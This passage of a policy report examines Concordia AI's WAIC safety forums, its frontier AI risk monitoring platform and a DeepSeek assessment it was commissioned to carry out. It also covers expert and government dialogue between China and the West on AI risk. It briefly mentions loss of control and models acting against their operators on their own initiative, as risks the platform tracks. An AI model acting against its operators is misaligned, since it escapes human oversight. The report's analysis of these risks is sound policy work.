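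Specialists Guan consulted concluded that a single test before release was no longer enough. They expected agents to need identity checks, limits on their permissions, records of their actions and a way to respond to abnormal behaviour as it happens. Most of these controls depend on whoever runs the agent, so they are harder to guarantee for an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers without them. The developer also cannot take the model back once others have downloaded it. But outside researchers can study such a model closely, and companies can adapt it without depending on a foreign supplier. That September, Concordia AI published a separate analysis of how China weighs these risks and benefits.

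Concordia AI and its partners also released a draft report at the forum on emergency response to frontier AI risks and invited comments on it. The report covers what governments and companies should do after a frontier model or system has caused harm. The 2024 forum had focused on preventing harm. WAIC's 2025 action plan on global AI governance had called for emergency response among its safety measures, but Concordia AI pointed out that nobody had publicly identified a government body to carry out the plan.

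Cybersecurity was a particular concern at the 2026 conference. Tse told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion in China about cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure, especially against risks from frontier models. A year earlier, none of the 18 models in the Shanghai evaluation had crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks.

### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

The release backed by the most data was version 2.0 of Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Concordia AI built the platform to fill two gaps, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, a post about the first version. Developers publish assessments of their own models, but they use different methods and nobody independently checks the results. Outside evaluators usually test a model only once, so their results do not show how its risks change over time.

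The platform gives each model a Risk Index in each field, which takes account of both its dangerous abilities and its safeguards. A very capable model with strong safeguards can therefore have a lower index than a weaker model that readily helps an attacker. The figures from Guan's report show how the coverage grew:

| | First version | Version 2.0 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 | 16 |
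| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, biological, chemical, loss of control | The same four and harmful manipulation |
| Models | – | More than 80 |
| Benchmarks in the related database | – | More than 200 |

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks. The database lists the benchmarks available for measuring these risks, but Concordia AI does not necessarily run every one on every model.

The first version showed sharply rising risks in all four fields over the previous year. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported more mixed results for the first quarter, with safeguards against misuse improving but safety against loss of control stagnating. This partly supports Bengio's warning two months later that safeguards might not keep up. Developers had made progress on getting models to refuse dangerous requests, which is a different problem from keeping models from acting against their operators on their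 own initiative.

On August 12, Concordia AI announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The size of the increase is hard to interpret without the underlying scores. An index can rise because models become more capable, because their safeguards get worse, or because the evaluators change the tests or the formula, as can happen when a platform moves to a new version. The platform compares models, but many of the dangers Du described come from the tools and permissions a company gives an agent.

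In November 2026, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek had commissioned. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. AI Frontiers had noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of safety commitments by Chinese companies, so commissioning an outside assessment is a notable change.

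These terms prevent the client from editing an unfavourable report, but they do not remove every conflict of interest. Concordia AI rated DeepSeek and other developers on the first version of its public platform, and an evaluator that hopes for more commissions has a reason not to offend a client. Concordia AI did at least name the client and disclose the terms, whereas in 2024 it disclosed consulting income without naming the companies that paid it.

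## What the forums achieved as a channel between China and the West

The leading Western AI companies were more involved in Concordia AI's 2023 events than in its first forum at WAIC in 2024, where OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had no speakers. In 2025, WIRED reported that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major American laboratory to send staff to WAIC. Chinese state television reported that leading foreign companies took part in the 2026 forum, but none of the five speakers Concordia AI named at the top of its takeaways came from a company.

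The table compares the events for which we have some account of who came. It leaves out 2025 because Concordia AI's English recap of that year's conference doesn't list the speakers at Concordia AI's own forum.

| Event | Guests | AI developers | Officials and UN figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, June 2023 | – | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | A Chinese vice-minister, at the wider conference |
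| Hong Kong, December 2023 | 13 | Anthropic | A Singaporean regulator |
| Shanghai, July 2024 | 26 | Shanghai AI Lab | A Shanghai official; three members of the UN's advisory body, one of them Singapore's chief AI officer |
| Shanghai, July 2026 | More than 20 | Shanghai AI Lab; Chinese and foreign companies | The UN's technology envoy and other UN representatives |

Safety testing and open-weight models were recurring subjects. Experts in Hong Kong and again in Shanghai in 2024 agreed that existing safety tests were inadequate, and by 2026 Concordia AI had its own monitoring platform to present. In Hong Kong, a Cambridge researcher questioned the release of open-weight models by developers in general. By 2026, the discussion focused on China, where companies were releasing their best models this way. The main new subjects were agents and emergency response.

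### One forum among many

Concordia AI's 2024 forum was probably more international than WAIC as a whole, though the available figures cover different years and use different definitions. Of the forum's 26 guests, 11 (42%) worked outside mainland China. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts 1,568 experts at the 2026 conference, of whom 432 (about 28%) were foreign guest speakers. Many organizers were competing for the same visitors. Concordia AI counted 15 WAIC forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The whole 2026 conference had 158 forums, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

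Foreign visitors in July 2026 could also meet the same people at other events. On July 18, the day before Concordia AI's forum, a Tsinghua institute gathered more than 300 representatives of governments, UN agencies, companies and universities (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action*, 2026). That evening, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) held a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of British, American, Dutch, Singaporean, South Korean and Indian delegations and science officials from foreign embassies (Tsinghua University, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, 2026). Xue Lan spoke at both the dialogue and Concordia AI's forum, and Shanghai AI Lab had a speaker at each.

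CnAISDA is a coalition of universities, laboratories and think tanks that started in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Five months later it ran the first WAIC plenary devoted to safety, where an official of the national planning commission said that the founders had the government's support. A new version of Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments was also released there, with a pledge to take part in international dialogue on safety, and the number of signatories rose from 17 to 22. Concordia AI has no such mandate to represent China, which foreign guests may see as an advantage if they want to talk without dealing with a government-backed body.

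### Chinese views in English

The forums' best-documented achievement is making Chinese experts' views available to people who don't read Chinese. For example, Concordia AI's 2024 summary gives Zhang Linghan's reasons for preferring a value-based approach to regulation, and readers can look for her talk among the recordings on YouTube.

It is less clear how much of this was new. Zhang Ya-Qin had published his five safety measures a month before the 2024 forum, and Zhou Bowen had explained the 45-degree law on the conference's main stage the day before it. The forum's own contribution was to have Chinese and foreign specialists respond to each other, as Xue Lan and Tino Cuéllar did when they discussed the official talks in Geneva.

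Concordia AI's newsletter probably does more than the forum to make Chinese thinking understandable to Western readers. Soon after the US and Chinese presidents met in May 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarized what three scholars and a state-linked think tank had written about the coming talks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was open to the two countries exchanging incident reports and model evaluation methods. She said China would not accept risk frameworks that the United States had defined alone, and she did not want security used as a reason to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. Specific positions like these are more useful to a negotiator than another call for cooperation. The newsletter's takeaways from the 2026 forum had drawn 13 likes on its page, compared with 35 for an analysis of open-weight models that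 September, although likes are a poor measure of readership.

A harder problem is that foreign readers who rely on the forum summaries are likely to overestimate how many Chinese developers are concerned about loss of control. Loss of control over agents was one of three themes at Concordia AI's forum in the week of the 2026 conference. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gave its contributors' impressions of the conference for the Asia Society, an American institution. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin reported that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. His contacts close to the regulators said "safety" mainly meant security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

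Graylin did not name the people he spoke to. Paul Triolo left the same conference more hopeful. He thought Chinese institutions no longer disputed that frontier AI needs dedicated safety bodies, and were now working out how to divide the work. Both accounts could be true if specialist institutes have moved faster than the companies. Concordia AI's speakers have come mostly from such institutes and from universities.

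Almost all public information about what people said at the forums comes from Concordia AI, the organizer. In its recap of WAIC 2025, Concordia AI called the companies' disclosures about their safety commitments "relatively generic", but the 2024 forum summary contains no comparable criticism of any speaker. There is little independent coverage. When Triolo listed the Chinese bodies that had appeared together in the safety discussions at WAIC 2026, he included Shanghai AI Lab, two research institutes, the standards bodies and the main developers, but not Concordia AI.

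### Contacts between experts

The best evidence of continuing contact is a private workshop, "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI", that Concordia AI co-hosted beside WAIC 2025. Its five partners were the Carnegie Endowment, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford China Policy Lab, and two Tsinghua institutes, one for international security and one for AI governance. Three of the five had sent speakers to the 2024 forum: Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan came from Carnegie, Robert Trager from the Oxford Martin initiative, and Xue Lan from Tsinghua's AI governance institute. The workshop's subject was narrower and more practical than the forum's.

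The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This lets people speak more freely than on a public stage, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the result. Concordia AI said that participants came from industry, universities, think tanks and international organizations in China and several other regions, but it did not publish their names or any conclusions. The partners may have known each other well before 2024, in which case the forum only gave them another occasion to meet.

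The same doubt applies to the speakers' overlap with other international groups. The four scientists who founded IDAIS in 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, all spoke at Concordia AI's events in 2023 or 2024. Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and Trager, who spoke in 2024, attended the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai a year later, according to the IDAIS web page, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

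The Singapore Consensus, an international effort to agree on priorities for safety research, draws on many of the same people. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), lists a planning committee of eight, four of whom had spoken at the 2024 forum. The fourteen-member steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes Brian Tse and nine people who had spoken at Concordia AI's events by 2024.

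These names are equally consistent with a lasting network and with a small circle of people who already agreed. Bengio, Dawn Song, Xue and Zhang had signed the same paper in *Science* before they met at the 2024 forum, so Concordia AI did not need to introduce them or persuade them that the risks were serious. The forums also drew guests from outside this circle, including a tester from a government research institute, several law scholars and a Shanghai city official in 2024, and Alondra Nelson and the UN's technology envoy in 2026. If specialists like these went on to work with foreign colleagues they had met there, the forums would have achieved something that IDAIS had not, but no published record shows whether they did.

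### Joint work and signed statements

No documented edition of the forum ended in a joint statement by its Chinese and Western guests. Concordia AI released reports at or around the forums, but its known co-authors on the Hong Kong draft and the 2025 risk framework are Chinese institutions. These documents make Chinese work easier to compare with Western work, but they are not agreements between the two sides.

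Scientists from both sides reach such agreements at IDAIS. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival Cold War blocs discussed nuclear weapons and helped lay the groundwork for arms control treaties. The statement from the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 called on developers to provide assurance that their systems are safe, on countries to commit to verifiable red lines, and on funders to support AI that is safe by design. Tse signed it as a participant, but the Safe AI Forum, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Lab organized the meeting.

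Speakers at Concordia AI's forum had asked for red lines and safe-by-design research a year before the statement. But IDAIS scientists had already agreed on a set of red lines in March 2024, four months before the forum, so the speakers' requests do not show that the forum shaped the statement. If one group took ideas from the other, the forum's speakers more likely took them from IDAIS.

The dialogues have since become more specific. At their fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, the scientists warned that within a year people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds at which a model must be tested before release and, if necessary, its release delayed. They also wanted a legal compact to secure this, because they thought voluntary commitments were not enough. Tsinghua University's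 *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries the full text in Chinese and English.

A public forum with more than 20 speakers in a day could hardly negotiate a text like this. Sheehan's "safety in parallel" does not require one, only that experts can compare their methods and understand each other's terms. In 2024 Chris Meserole asked for a "shared vocabulary" for testing. At WAIC two years later, Graylin attended a session where the two countries were still being urged to agree on shared terms, along with a common way to classify and report AI incidents. This suggests that the vocabulary Meserole wanted did not yet exist. The proposed model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid dangerous encounters although neither trusted the other. Graylin found this the most practical proposal of the week.

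### The official talks

The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. Singer writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Later that year the two governments agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They then held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026.

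After the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, the first session took place that September during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. On November 11, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the countries had launched a new AI dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As of November 17, the November round had not yet taken place, and neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of early December,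 there is no known public confirmation that the round took place.

No source shows that Concordia AI's 2025 workshop on early warning and crisis coordination led to the incident channel. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua security institute that co-hosted the workshop, proposed in May 2026 that the two countries set up ways to communicate about AI incidents, and four months later their governments agreed to do so. No source connects her proposal to the workshop or to the agreement. The idea had an obvious precedent in older military hotlines, and Cai had made a similar proposal the same week as Xiao.

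Other explanations are at least as well supported. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden administration official recalls that Beijing at first responded coolly to American requests to discuss AI, but changed course when it realized that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose by talking. In 2026 Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The IDAIS statement a month earlier had focused mainly on the same risk, so if scientists influenced the agenda at all, IDAIS is a more likely source than the forum, though there is no direct evidence for its influence either.

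Visiting scientists have reached higher-ranking officials through WAIC and IDAIS than they are recorded as reaching at Concordia AI's forums. Around WAIC 2025, Geoffrey Hinton met Shanghai's party secretary, who sits on the Politburo, and a vice-minister of science. The most senior Chinese official who spoke at Concordia AI's 2024 forum was a deputy secretary-general of the city government. Access may also matter less than it seems, because a forum can suggest what government agencies should do but cannot create agencies able to do it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support for talks "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on the results.

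### Developers and regulators

Graylin's account of Chinese laboratories is the main evidence that the forums did not broadly influence developers. Three years after Concordia AI's first forum, the laboratories he met still regarded the existing rules as a burden. Several told him that American limits on computing power leave them less for testing. This may be true, but companies that want more chips also have an interest in saying it. Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make progress in China, and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects.

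Concordia AI's newsletters from September and October 2026 report that, after the July forum, China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control, ByteDance set up a safety department, and one Chinese model, GLM-5.3, came out in stages. But the companies and the regulator had other reasons to act, including the growing threat of cyberattacks and the approaching talks with Washington.

DeepSeek's decision to commission a risk assessment from Concordia AI is firmer evidence, because a leading developer accepted an outside evaluation. It shows trust in Concordia AI as an evaluator, but there is no published evidence that the arrangement began at a forum. Shanghai AI Lab has taken up more of the forums' agenda than any other developer, with a risk framework and accompanying tests. But in Hong Kong in 2023, its director was already calling for more work on alignment, and Triolo found little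 public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand access to other companies' models before release.
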